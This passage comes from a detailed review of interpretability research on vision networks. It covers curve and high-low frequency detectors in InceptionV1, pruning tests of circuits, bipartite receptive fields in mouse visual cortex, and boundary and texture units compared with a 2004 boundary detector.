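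Drawn curves gave finer control. The best ones raised a unit's response up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. The units tolerated a wide range of radii, and changes of color, brightness or fill had little effect. A tightly bent curve excited each unit over a wider range of rotations than a gentle one, because it contains a wider range of directions. A straight line, which is a curve of infinite radius, excited the units weakly and only within a narrow range.

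Drawings of corners helped separate a preference for curves from a preference for edges at a certain angle. A corner produced some response when either of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, and more when the whole corner was oriented like the curve. The response increased as the team gradually rounded the corner. One weakness was that some changes in angle or radius too small for a person to notice moved the response by several standard deviations.

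To find out how often the units respond to something else, one member of the team labeled more than 800 image crops for unit 379 as curve, imperfect curve, curve facing the wrong way, or unrelated, without seeing the unit's responses. Strong responses nearly always came from curves. However, strong responses are rare, and the unit outputs zero about 89% of the time, so the team also measured how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's total output. By this measure, a response of 1,000 that occurs once in 1,000 crops counts as much as a response of 10 that occurs once in ten. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the total.

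The team attributed much of this large remainder to faint curves that the labeler had missed, because they found such curves when they visualized which mixed3a units had contributed to the response. This evidence is weaker than the blind labels, since a picture made from the units that feed a curve detector is likely to contain curves.

### How the network builds a curve

The curve circuit runs through all five early layers. Gabor units in the first two layers feed early line units in conv2d2. Line and small-curve units then feed the curve units in mixed3a, which feed larger, more selective curve units in mixed3b. Some conv2d2 units respond most strongly to several concentric curves, which the team thought might help later units detect curves of different radii.

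The last step, from mixed3a curve units to mixed3b curve units, is the easiest to read. Olah and colleagues showed the 5 × 5 map of weights between two such units with the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. A smaller curve with the same tangent therefore excites the mixed3b unit at each point along its preferred curve. If the two units' orientations differ slightly, the weights are often stronger at the end where the smaller curve fits better.

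Mixed3a curve units facing the opposite way have negative weights along the same path. This probably explains why curve units in mixed3b do not respond to curves turned by 180°, while those in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly. Suppose a mixed3a unit outputs 10 for its preferred curve and 3 for the opposite curve, and its partner does the reverse. A mixed3b unit with weights of 1 from the first and −1 from the second gets 10 − 3 = 7 for the first unit's preferred curve and 3 − 10 = −7 for the opposite curve, and the ReLU turns the −7 into zero.

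Short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, slightly increase the response of these units, an effect that is still hard to explain from the circuit. The team saw it in curve units from many networks, including ones trained on photographs of places. They proposed that it might help detect wheel spokes, clock markings or fur, or be a side effect of how edge units inhibit each other, but they did not clearly favor any of these explanations.

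### A curve detector with handwritten weights

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account of the circuit by using it to build curve detectors, setting every weight in a small network by hand. The handmade units' responses to drawn curves approximated those of InceptionV1's trained units to the same curves, across a range of radii and orientations.

According to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, the network had about 50,000 parameters, and one member of the team chose their values without looking at the original weights. Symmetry made this manageable, because all ten curve units use nearly the same circuit at different angles, as do many of the units that feed them. Shah estimated that this reduces the amount a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters.

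The experiment with the handmade network shows that the proposed method is enough to produce curve tuning on simple drawings. It cannot show that InceptionV1 uses only this method, because different weights can produce similar responses. Unlike InceptionV1, the handmade network was not robust to colors and textures, so it lacked part of what makes the real units work on photographs. Some of what it lacked may lie in the real units' connections to color and texture units.

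### Recurring patterns in the weights

Several of these circuits detect two or more versions of a pattern separately and then add them together, which Olah and colleagues called "unioning over cases". Complex Gabor units do this for light and dark, and line units do it for the hues on either side. In much later layers of InceptionV1, separate units for dogs' heads facing left and right feed a unit that responds to both.

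Another pattern is equivariance, in which a change to the image has the same effect as switching from one unit to another in the family. Rotate a curve, and a different curve unit responds. In the weights, this means that

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where W is the weight between units a and b, and T replaces each unit with its rotated counterpart. For larger filters, the map of weights has to rotate as well. The same rule can apply to other changes. In one circuit for color center-surround units, each unit receives excitation from the unit with the same hue in the layer below and inhibition from those with slightly different hues. High-low frequency detectors also follow it, with excitation from fine texture on a side that rotates from unit to unit.

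These patterns mean the network builds many units from a few templates, but the published examples make the network look neater than it is. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues said they picked four curve units spaced 90° apart because their weights were clean, and chose the hue examples for the same reason. They warned that some families lack a rotated copy and that one member may be wired slightly differently from the rest.

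The team also made a prediction that did not depend on hand-picked weights. If the natural families really consist of rotated copies, a network forced to form rotated copies should develop similar families. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be insensitive to rotation. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they found curve, boundary, divot and oriented fur families. However, they matched the families by eye, and the network classified photographs very poorly because nobody had tuned it.

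### Small weights and pruning tests

The most important objection to these circuits is that the team interpreted the strongest connections and left out most of the others. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the curve units have many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. A unit in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b has 256 × 25 = 6,400 expanded weights. Suppose 20 of them are 1, the other 6,380 are 0.01, and every input is 1. The strong weights then contribute 20 and the weak ones 63.8. If the weak weights instead have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.8, positive or negative. Whether small weights matter therefore depends on how they and their inputs vary together, which a diagram of the largest weights cannot show.

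Pruning tests this by removing connections and measuring what changes. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, removed whole kernels, meaning the maps between one input channel and one output channel, without retraining the network. Their preferred score for a kernel was

S = average of |a × ∂f/∂a|,

where a is the kernel's output at one position and ∂f/∂a is how much the target unit's response f changes when a rises slightly. A kernel scores highly only if it is active and its output affects the target. They kept the kernels with the highest scores and compared the target's responses before and after pruning on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

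The tests covered 60 units in each of several networks, including AlexNet and Inception. Keeping the kernels with the highest gradient-based scores preserved the units' responses better than keeping those with the largest weights. A kernel with large weights several layers down may feed a unit that hardly affects the target. Weight size alone is therefore an unreliable guide for tracing a circuit through many layers, although these results are weaker evidence about a circuit that spans only one layer.

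Hamblin and colleagues then pruned circuits for all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In a version of the network trained to favor small weights, every unit's responses correlated above 0.99 with the originals when half of the relevant kernels remained. With 20% or fewer, results varied widely between units. One third-layer unit's responses stayed highly correlated with the originals when only 13 of its 12,864 kernels remained. Its feature visualization looked complicated, but the remaining circuit mostly detected a magenta dot to the right of center.

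This supports the idea that a few connections can explain much of a unit's behavior, but correlation can miss important changes in the unit's responses. Halving every response leaves the correlation at 1, even though the next layer would receive different values. The correlation can also stay high when pruning changes the response to a rare pattern.

One of their case studies tested how a circle unit in AlexNet's fourth layer is built. They presented quarter-circle arcs of various sizes and angles, then pruned the network to preserve the unit's response to a single arc. The resulting circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. Circuits for arcs at two different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels. Corners inhibited the unit, also through separate circuits for different angles. This is strong evidence that the unit combines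 separate detectors for differently oriented parts, as the InceptionV1 diagrams suggest, and that inhibition helps it distinguish a circle from a square.

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, later used pruning to extract a circuit from AlexNet for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With roughly half of the connections left, the circuits had an average accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, improved the method by pruning positive and negative connections separately to keep them in balance. The new circuits used 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the full network.

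The early layers barely shrank, however. On average, the circuits kept about 93% of the weights in AlexNet's first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth. The first layer has about 35,000 of the network's 60 million weights, so it has almost no effect on the overall figure of 6%. Recognizing almost any category apparently requires nearly all of the edge and color filters. These figures do not show how many weights a particular curve or fur unit needs, because a category can depend on many early units even if each has a simple circuit.

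Other tests remove units instead of connections. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) compares the effect of removing every unit in a circuit with that of removing the same number of units outside it, which controls for the damage that any removal would cause. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) describes a method for extracting circuits that causally affect a vision model's output. Unlike a weight diagram, these tests measure whether the proposed parts matter when the network processes an image.

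*Visualizing Weights* suggested in 2021 that networks with few nonzero weights might avoid the problem of small weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tried this in language models and found that setting most weights to zero made circuits easier to interpret but made models of the same size less capable. A replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but questioned whether the readable circuits reflect what the model computes.

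The choice of parts also affects how well a circuit explains a network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared circuits of single units, many of them polysemantic, with circuits of features learned from the network's activity. The feature circuits were better at reproducing the model's behavior and including the parts it needed. That experiment used transformers, which have a different design from InceptionV1. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that, for InceptionV1's curves, a single block of learned directions covers every orientation, where the 2020 account used ten separate units.

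## High-low frequency detectors, 2021–2026

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a family of fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or coarse content on the other. The OpenAI team had not expected this family. Curve detectors had been a fairly easy case for reading circuits, because biologists already knew of similar cells and it is not hard to guess how edges could combine into a curve. A method that explained only expected features would be much less useful. Five years after the paper, neuroscientists reported cells in mouse V1 with a partly similar preference.

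### Evidence for a response to frequency

The team began with feature visualizations, which showed a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. For unit 136, they also generated deliberately varied images. The difference in frequency remained in all of them, though other details changed.

The photographs that most strongly activated unit 136 often showed a sharp subject, such as the mesh of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, in front of a blurred background. The unit also responded to patterns without blur, including the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen and the text of a watermark. High-low frequency detectors therefore respond to some changes in texture that are not the edge of an object. The boundary detectors in the next layer use them as one cue among several.

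For a more controlled test, the team used synthetic images with a high-frequency pattern next to a low-frequency one, rotating each image and varying the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded only within a limited range of orientations, and the family covered all 360°. Rotating an image by 180° swaps the two patterns' sides, so a different unit responds. Varying the ratio helped check that the preferred orientation did not depend on a particular pair of frequencies.

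This evidence is good but less complete than that for curve detectors. The team looked at the photographs that activated these units most strongly but did not label a sample from the full range of responses, so it is unclear how much of the units' output comes from images without a change in frequency.

### Two factors and their arrangement

The team considered two ways a network could build a high-low frequency detector. The detector could combine lower-layer units that already respond to a change of texture in a certain direction, or it could combine lower-layer units that respond to fine or coarse texture at any angle, using its weights to assign them to different sides of its receptive field.

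The weights supported the second explanation. Most of the large weights from conv2d2 to unit 110 were either positive on the left and negative on the right, or the reverse. The conv2d2 units with one pattern generally respond to fine textures, and those with the other pattern to coarse ones. The other detectors used the same two groups of units, with the weights arranged at different angles.

To describe these groups more precisely, the team used a one-sided non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights with a few simpler patterns. Let Wⱼ(p, i) be the expanded weight from conv2d2 unit i to detector j at position p. The factorization is

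Wⱼ(p, i) ≈ Sⱼ₁(p) C₁(i) + Sⱼ₂(p) C₂(i), with C₁(i) ≥ 0 and C₂(i) ≥ 0.

C₁ and C₂ give each lower-layer unit's share in the two factors. Sⱼ₁ and Sⱼ₂ map where each factor excites or inhibits the detector. The method is one-sided because only the shares must be nonnegative.

This restriction separates the two groups. The two maps are almost exact opposites (Sⱼ₂ ≈ −Sⱼ₁), so the weights are roughly Sⱼ₁(p) × [C₁(i) − C₂(i)]. Without the restriction, a single factor with positive and negative shares could therefore describe both groups.

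No single unit dominates either factor. The five largest weights range from 0.93 to 0.55 in one factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the other. Feature visualizations of the factors showed a generic fine pattern for one and a generic coarse pattern for the other, so the team called them the high-frequency and low-frequency factors.

A two-part factorization returns two factors whatever the weights are, so the team also tested how the factors respond to images filled with a single frequency at various angles. The high-frequency factor responded to fine patterns and the low-frequency factor to coarse ones, mostly regardless of angle. A second factorization, using weights traced back to conv2d1, gave a similar pair.

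The spatial maps then set the detector's orientation. Here is a simplified pair for a detector that prefers fine texture on the left:

```
 high-frequency factor      low-frequency factor

      1   0  -1                  -1   0   1
      2   0  -2                  -2   0   2
      1   0  -1                  -1   0   1
```

Suppose the high-frequency factor outputs 5 in fine texture and 1 in a smooth region, and the low-frequency factor does the reverse. The weights in each outer column add up to 4 or −4.

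| Image | High-frequency factor | Low-frequency factor | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, smooth right | 20 − 4 = 16 | −4 + 20 = 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Fine everywhere | 20 − 20 = 0 | −4 + 4 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth left, fine right | 4 − 20 = −16 | −20 + 4 = −16 | −32 | 0 |

Rotating both maps by 90° gives a detector for fine texture above or below smooth content, without changing the units in either factor. The circuit works like a first-layer edge filter, but compares amounts of texture instead of brightness.

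Some details do not fit this account well. Unit 181 in conv2d2 already responds to a contrast between textures, but its weights to detector 70 follow the same pattern as those from detectors of fine texture. If detector 70 used the orientation of unit 181's contrast, those weights should form a positive stripe along the dividing line. The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why those colors appear on the fine-textured side of the feature visualizations.

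The expanded weights are another reason for caution, because they leave out the ReLU in the bottleneck. A bottleneck also forces the weights into a product of two smaller sets, much as the factorization does, which could make the factors look cleaner than they are. The team answered the second concern by finding similar factors in networks without a bottleneck at that point.

### The same family in other networks

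The team found similar individual units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, a 50-layer residual network. In each network, the family covered the full circle of orientations. To compare depths, the team divided the number of the layer containing the units by the network's total number of layers. The units were at about 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and about 33% in both Inception networks. These depths are strikingly similar for such different designs, although AlexNet has only five convolutional layers, so its figure could take only a few widely spaced values.

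Factorizing the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 again produced a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor with nearly opposite maps. The circuit, like the units, therefore seems to recur across these models.

All of these networks learned to classify objects. In a copy of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, the team found three candidate high-low frequency detectors, for frequency changes from bottom to top, left to right and top to bottom. They expected the family to appear with most practical datasets, but acknowledged that someone could construct one where it does not.

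These comparisons were visual, and the article neither counts the units in the other networks nor measures how closely their responses match those in InceptionV1. It also reports no experiment that removes high-low frequency detectors. The weights show that later units receive input from them, but not how much boundary detection or classification accuracy would suffer without them. The loss could be small if another unit carries similar information or if the network rarely depends on this cue.

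### Two-part receptive fields in mouse cortex

The OpenAI team speculated in 2021 that frequency might be a common cue in natural vision too. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, came to a similar idea by asking which changes to an image a V1 cell tolerates. Researchers had used gratings to discover that complex cells tolerate shifts in phase, but finding other kinds of tolerance might require stimuli that nobody had thought to draw.

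There is not enough time in an experiment to try every possible image on a cell, so Ding and colleagues used a fitted network to choose the images. The procedure formed a closed loop:

1. On the first day, they showed 5,100 grayscale ImageNet photographs to an awake mouse and recorded thousands of cells in layers 2 and 3 of V1. A fluorescent protein made active cells brighter under a microscope.
2. Overnight, they trained four copies of a small convolutional network to predict each cell's response to any image. The network also took account of eye movements, pupil size and running speed.
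3. For each selected cell, they used the network to synthesize the single most exciting image and then 20 varied images that should also excite the cell strongly.
4. On the second day, they showed the synthesized images to the same mouse and recorded the same cells.

The predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses, after correction for noise, across 33,714 cells in 14 mice. To produce the 20 images, the program minimized

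L = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ minᵢ,ⱼ d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ),

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r* is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and d is the difference between two images, pixel by pixel. The first term disappears once every image reaches 85% of the maximum. The second pushes apart the two most similar images, with λ setting its strength. If it used the average difference instead, the program could produce two clusters of near-copies.

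Some cells had 20 almost identical images, as a simple cell would. A small group had gratings that differed only in phase, as expected for complex cells. For others, the images looked like different crops of one texture. Many cells showed a new combination, in which one part of the receptive field responded only to a fixed pattern while the other responded to shifted crops of a texture. Ding and colleagues called these bipartite cells. The amount of variation between a cell's 20 images formed a continuous range from simple-like to complex-like, rather than marking bipartite cells as a separate class.

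To test the two-part description, they built new images according to a rule:

image = m_V T + m_F B.

B is the image that most excites the cell, and T is a texture optimized for that cell. The masks m_V and m_F select the variable and fixed parts of the receptive field. Each new image uses a different crop of T but keeps the same piece of B. In the comparison images, the texture filled the whole receptive field. The results below all come from recordings in live mice.

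| Images | Average response | Relative to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 varied images | 75% | most exciting image |
| Two-part images | 86% | varied images |
| One texture across the whole receptive field | 31% | varied images |
| Most exciting image, fixed part masked | 74% | most exciting image |
| Most exciting image, variable part masked | 33% | most exciting image |
| Two-part images, fixed part replaced with random photograph patches | 55% | original two-part images |
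| Two-part images, texture replaced with another cell's | 74% | original two-part images |

The gap between 86% and 31% is the strongest evidence that many cells do not tolerate shifts across their whole receptive field. With the fixed part masked, the cells still gave about three-quarters of their response. Ding and colleagues called both parts "necessary", but the word suits the variable part better. The masks did not fully hide what they covered, which probably made both parts seem less important than they are.

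Most of these tests used cells that tolerated more variation than usual. In five of the mice, Ding and colleagues instead chose cells at random from the about 79% of recorded cells whose responses were reliable and predictable, and the main result held.

### Whether the fitted network created the pattern

The fitted model is itself a convolutional network, and similar networks learn high-low frequency detectors from photographs, so a two-part pattern might come from the model instead of the mouse. In *How mice see* (2026), a University of Göttingen press release, Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, said the images "are not fantasies of our AI model" because experiments in mice had confirmed the predictions.

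The recordings answer much of the objection. The varied images produced 75% of the maximum response, close to the predicted 85%. Two sets of control images were closer to the most exciting image pixel by pixel but produced weaker responses. Images altered in random directions produced 55% of the response to the varied images, and natural photographs produced 63%. The model had therefore identified particular changes that the cells tolerate. Using the activity of many cells in the mice's V1, a simple classifier could also tell two of the varied images apart with a median accuracy of 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

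Ding and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on noisy responses from simulated simple and complex cells. The procedure produced the expected gratings, so the network does not impose two-part patterns on every cell. For the real cells, the new images stayed similar to the originals when they changed the starting images, the random starting weights, the measure of variety, the synthesis method and the network design.

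Imaging could also have mixed signals from neighboring cells, but electrode recordings from six other mice gave similar scores for variation and two-part structure. These scores did not depend on how contaminated each cell's signal was.

The closed loop tests only the kinds of image that the model proposes, so it can miss other kinds that would also excite the cell. Changing the network's design reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because every version was trained on responses to the same kind of photographs.

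### Results found only in the model

An earlier version of the study, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), states more explicitly which controls relied on predicted responses. In one, both parts of the receptive field received shifting textures, and the predicted response fell to 69% of that for the two-part images. In another, a fixed pattern and a texture overlapped across the whole receptive field, producing 88% of the predicted response and 75% of the variety of the two-part images. The second difference is fairly modest, so the evidence for a clean spatial division is weaker than the evidence against a single texture.

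The link to spatial frequency also depends on the model. In the synthesized two-part images, 76.5% of cells had higher frequencies in the variable part than in the fixed part. Simulated simple and complex cells showed almost no such difference. Ding and colleagues then inserted patches of natural photographs into one part at a time and predicted the responses. For 79.1% of cells, predicted responses tended to be weaker when the fixed part had higher frequencies, and for 64.8%, they tended to be stronger when the variable part had higher frequencies. But the median correlations were only −0.14 and 0.09, so frequency alone explains little of the variation in response to these patches.

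To see whether the cells might help detect objects, the researchers used 11,788 bird photographs in which people had outlined each bird. They searched more than a million crops for those with the highest predicted responses. In these crops, the division between a cell's two parts tended to line up with the bird's outline. The match was significantly better than in random crops for 51.4% of cells and significantly worse for 4.9%.

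They then replaced the birds and backgrounds with gratings. The images formed four equally large sets, with either one grating throughout or two regions that differed in frequency, orientation or both. For 99.1% of cells, the most exciting image contained a boundary: 39.2% preferred a difference in frequency alone, 21.6% in orientation alone and 38.3% in both. Because three of the four sets had boundaries, a random choice would favor them 75% of the time. Simulated simple and complex cells are a better comparison. The simple cells preferred a single grating in 83.3% of cases, and the complex cells in 75%.

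The bird and grating tests did not involve live mice. The recordings show that cells respond to two-part images, most of which happen to combine fine and coarse content. However, the researchers did not vary frequency alone while recording.

The study also examined how the cells connect, using an existing dataset that combines responses from one mouse's visual cortex with a detailed map of its wiring. This analysis covered 19 sending cells and 706 connected pairs. On average, the receiving cell tolerated more variation than the sending cell, by 0.16 on the study's scale, compared with 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. The slightly larger difference in connected pairs fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that cells build tolerance by pooling less tolerant inputs, but it does not explain how a bipartite cell gets its two parts. Researchers have not yet found a mouse equivalent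 of the high-frequency and low-frequency factors in InceptionV1.

### How closely the cells match the units

In the abstract of the 2025 version, Ding and colleagues said that similar patterns strongly activate some artificial units, and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The 2026 abstract omits this. In the 2026 discussion, they say that bipartite cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors, and that the combination "may be" a shared feature of biological and artificial vision. They cite the 2021 article for the parallel and report no direct comparison of the cells with classifier units.

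The evidence supports the more cautious wording. Both groups respond to a difference in frequency across the receptive field, and both may help mark boundaries. But the main property of bipartite cells is that one part tolerates shifts and the other does not, and the OpenAI team never tested their units for this. In the units' circuit, the maps for fine and coarse texture are nearly mirror images, and there is no sign that one side needs a fixed pattern. The mouse experiments used grayscale images, so they cannot show whether the cells share the units' slight preference for green and magenta.

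A direct comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could synthesize 20 varied images for each of the fifteen units, divide the receptive field by the same rule, and measure how the two-part images perform. Ding and colleagues also recommended testing other species, since V1 is organized differently in primates.

### Figures and backgrounds in mouse vision

Cells that respond to boundaries could help an animal separate an object from its background, but earlier experiments suggest that this ability is limited in mice. Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, trained animals to touch the side of a screen that contained a square figure. In one condition, the figure's stripes ran at right angles to those in the background, and in another they had the same orientation but were offset. In the third, both figure and background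 contained random patterns with the frequency content of natural images. The figure and background always moved in opposite directions, so an animal that could use this motion would not need to rely on texture.

Mice reached 88% accuracy with crossed stripes after 7 days and 77% with shifted stripes after 9 days, but only about 71% with the natural patterns after 13 days. Two macaques exceeded 90% in all three conditions in their first session. After slower training, three of four mice learned the natural patterns, but their accuracy fell to 60% on new ones. Their accuracy on the familiar patterns stayed at 87% when the motion stopped. The mice had apparently memorized which side to touch for each pattern.

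Poor eyesight does not explain the difference. Treeshrews failed in the same way as mice, but mouse lemurs, small primates with about the same visual acuity as treeshrews, succeeded. Mice also learned much faster when the figure moved over a still background, which shows that they could see the motion. *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* reports that mice can also tell types of texture apart, and that cells in LM, a secondary visual area, are more selective for texture than cells in V1.

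Luongo and colleagues then recorded from the visual areas V1, LM and RL while the square appeared at 128 positions. If a cell signaled "figure" regardless of texture, its map of responses to these positions should be similar in every condition. Across 736 cells, the average correlation between maps was close to zero in all three areas. With 200 cells, a linear decoder explained 89% of the variation in the figure's horizontal position for crossed stripes, 53% for shifted stripes and 9% for natural patterns. The team did not record from primates with the same stimuli, so the contrast with primate cells relies on earlier studies.

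When the researchers applied the decoder to the middle and later layers of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, they found the same ranking, with the best performance for crossed stripes and the worst for natural patterns. A model made only of simple oriented filters could locate the figure with crossed stripes but not in the other two conditions. A feedforward network can therefore reproduce the mouse's dependence on texture without a separate mechanism for finding objects.

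These results limit what bipartite cells can do, but they do not contradict Ding and colleagues' findings. A cell tuned to a difference in frequency should help little when the figure and background have the same frequency content, as they did in the natural-pattern condition. Bipartite cells also depend on the particular texture in their variable part, since another cell's texture reduced the response to 74%. They could therefore mark some boundaries without providing a general signal for objects. Neither study recorded mouse cells while a figure differed from its background only in spatial frequency, the condition in which bipartite cells should be most useful.

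## Boundary and texture units

Brightness edges alone are an unreliable sign of an object's boundary. A shadow on pavement or the stripes of a shirt can produce sharp edges where no object ends, while a gray moth on gray bark may have an outline with almost no change in brightness. Some units in mixed3b combine edges with changes in color and texture. Computer vision researchers had designed a detector on the same principle years earlier.

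### Boundaries drawn by people

*Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries* (Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, 2004) defined a boundary as a contour where the image passes from one object or surface to another. The usual tool at the time was the Canny detector, which marks steps in brightness. It marked many false boundaries inside textured regions and missed borders between textures of similar average brightness.

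At each pixel, their own detector draws a small circle, cuts it in half at one of eight angles and compares the two halves. It makes separate histograms of brightness, color and texture for each half. For texture, it first applies 13 small filters, most of them oriented, and sorts pixels with similar responses into groups called textons. The texture histogram counts the pixels in each group. The difference between two histograms g and h is

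χ²(g, h) = ½ Σᵢ (gᵢ − hᵢ)² / (gᵢ + hᵢ),

where gᵢ and hᵢ are the shares of pixels in bin i. The result is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that do not overlap. Some idealized cases show why one cue is not enough:

| Two halves of the circle | Difference in average brightness | Brightness χ² | Texture χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dark, plain light | large | 1 | 0 |
| Fine black and white stripes, plain mid-gray | 0 | 1 | 1 |
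| Vertical stripes, horizontal stripes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same stripes on both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A logistic function then turns the three differences into a probability:

P(boundary) = 1 / (1 + exp(3.08 − 0.31B − 0.53C − 0.44T)),

where B, C and T are the brightness, color and texture differences, each divided by its standard deviation. If B is 4 and the others are 0, the probability is 14%. If all three are 4, it is 88%.

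The weights came from photographs that people had divided into "things" or "parts of things", with five to ten people per photograph. Martin and colleagues used 200 photographs for training and 100 for testing. Precision (P) is the share of detected boundary pixels that match a boundary someone drew, and recall (R) is the share of drawn boundaries that the detector finds. The F-measure, 2PR/(P + R), combines the two.

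| Detector | F-measure |
|---|---|
| Canny | 0.58 |
| Color alone | 0.60 |
| Texture alone | 0.61 |
| Brightness alone | 0.62 |
| Brightness and texture | 0.65 |
| Brightness, color and texture | 0.67 |
| Median person, compared with the others | 0.80 |

The full detector closed about two-fifths of the gap between the Canny detector and people. Closing part of the remaining gap probably requires knowledge of whole objects. In one photograph, people agreed on the top edge of a man's shoulder although the image had no visible change there, and no detector found it. In preliminary tests, people who saw only small patches did about as well as the best detector.

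The team also tried more flexible ways to combine the cues, hoping to find rules such as ignoring a brightness edge when the texture is the same on both sides. None scored more than 0.01 higher than a weighted sum, which is also what a convolutional unit computes.

### Boundary detectors in mixed3b

Unit 345 in mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, units that detect edges, color contrast and line endings excite it, as do high-low frequency detectors. Line endings are a plausible cue because an object in front of a fence or tall grass cuts off the lines behind it.

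The unit's positive weights from the high-low frequency detectors run along a vertical line. They are about equally strong whichever side has the fine texture, so a sharp animal against a blurred hedge and a smooth vase against patterned wallpaper can both excite the unit. Complex Gabor units are similarly insensitive to which side is dark.

The OpenAI team ranked mixed3b units by the overall size of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors, to find where these detectors have the most influence. Eight of the top 20 units help detect some kind of boundary. Others respond to bumps, divots, lines or curves, and unit 276 responds to a texture in the center that differs from the texture around it.

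Inhibition from a high-low frequency detector can indicate that a region should continue. Unit 314, a "double boundary" detector, has positive weights where it prefers a boundary and negative weights where one would interrupt the object. Here is an invented unit for a vertical strip, such as a pole:

```
 vertical boundaries      horizontal boundaries

    1   0   1                  0   0   0
    1   0   1                  0  -2   0
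    1   0   1                  0   0   0
```

Suppose each boundary gives a response of 2 at every position it crosses. An unbroken pole has two long sides, which contribute 6 × 2 = 12. If the pole is two stacked objects, the border between them contributes −4 and the total falls to 8. The unit therefore responds more strongly to the unbroken pole. However, a lack of inhibition is weak evidence of continuity, since two objects with the same texture may meet without exciting any high-low frequency detector.

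The evidence that these units detect boundaries comes from their weights, feature visualizations and the photographs that activate them most strongly. The article reports no score for them on a benchmark of human-drawn boundaries, so its evidence doesn't show how often they miss an outline or respond to a stripe. The name "boundary unit" may also be too simple, because later work split one of these units into a generic part and a part specific to fur.

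### The two designs side by side

| Step | Detector of 2004 | Boundary units in mixed3b |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the image | Histograms of brightness, color and textons | Units for edges, colors, line endings and textures |
| Compare two sides | χ² difference between half-circles | Lower units with opposite weights on each side |
| Ignore which side is which | Automatic, since χ²(g, h) = χ²(h, g) | Positive weights from detectors with opposite preferences |
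| Combine the cues | Weighted sum and logistic function | Weighted sum and ReLU |
| Use neighboring positions | Classifies each pixel separately | Weights arranged along a line or other shape |
| Count evidence against a boundary | Constant offset only | Negative weights at particular places and angles |
| Learn the weights | From boundaries that people drew | From the names of objects |

The 2004 detector discards the direction of a change as soon as it compares the half-circles, while InceptionV1 first computes separate responses for each direction and discards the difference a layer later. Other units in mixed3b can therefore still use the direction. For example, a unit that detects a textured center needs fine texture on the inside, so it must distinguish the two directions.

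The two designs also differ in scale. Each half-circle for color and texture had a radius of about six pixels in images of 240 × 160 pixels, while a mixed3b unit can cover up to 91 pixels of a 224-pixel image. The larger area should help with broken or faint outlines, but without scores on the same photographs, it is unclear which design finds boundaries better.

### How a unit responds to texture

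*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. A texture can therefore contain small shapes. For example, a picture packed with bottles is a texture, although a single bottle is an object.

The texture units of InceptionV1 range from generic to fairly specific. The generic ones respond to fine or coarse repeating detail, whatever its shape. Hatch units respond to crossing stripes, as in a pencil drawing. The more specific fur precursors in mixed3a respond to fur lying in roughly one direction. Biologists have also recorded responses to texture in V2.

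To detect a texture, a unit has to respond to a repeating pattern wherever its parts fall, and max pooling helps with this. If a stripe unit outputs 5 at every third position and 0 in between, pooling over 3 × 3 neighborhoods makes the output 5 everywhere in the striped region, and shifting the stripes does not change this. A 1 × 1 filter can then detect hatching by adding the pooled responses to vertical and horizontal stripes, even if the two kinds of stripe peak at slightly different places. The pooling branches of mixed3a and mixed3b also apply a 1 × 1 filter after max pooling, so they cannot specify how the parts of a pattern line up within the pooled neighborhood.

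Max pooling gives the same output for one strong edge as for several equally strong ones, but a filter with equal weights at all positions can distinguish them. If each edge produces a peak of 5, each weight is 1 and the bias is −10, then one edge gives max(0, 5 − 10) = 0 and four edges give 20 − 10 = 10 in any arrangement. A curve or boundary unit instead needs weights that vary by position, so that rearranging the same edges changes its response.

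Researchers summarize the texture of a whole image in a similar way with a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units responds at the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p),

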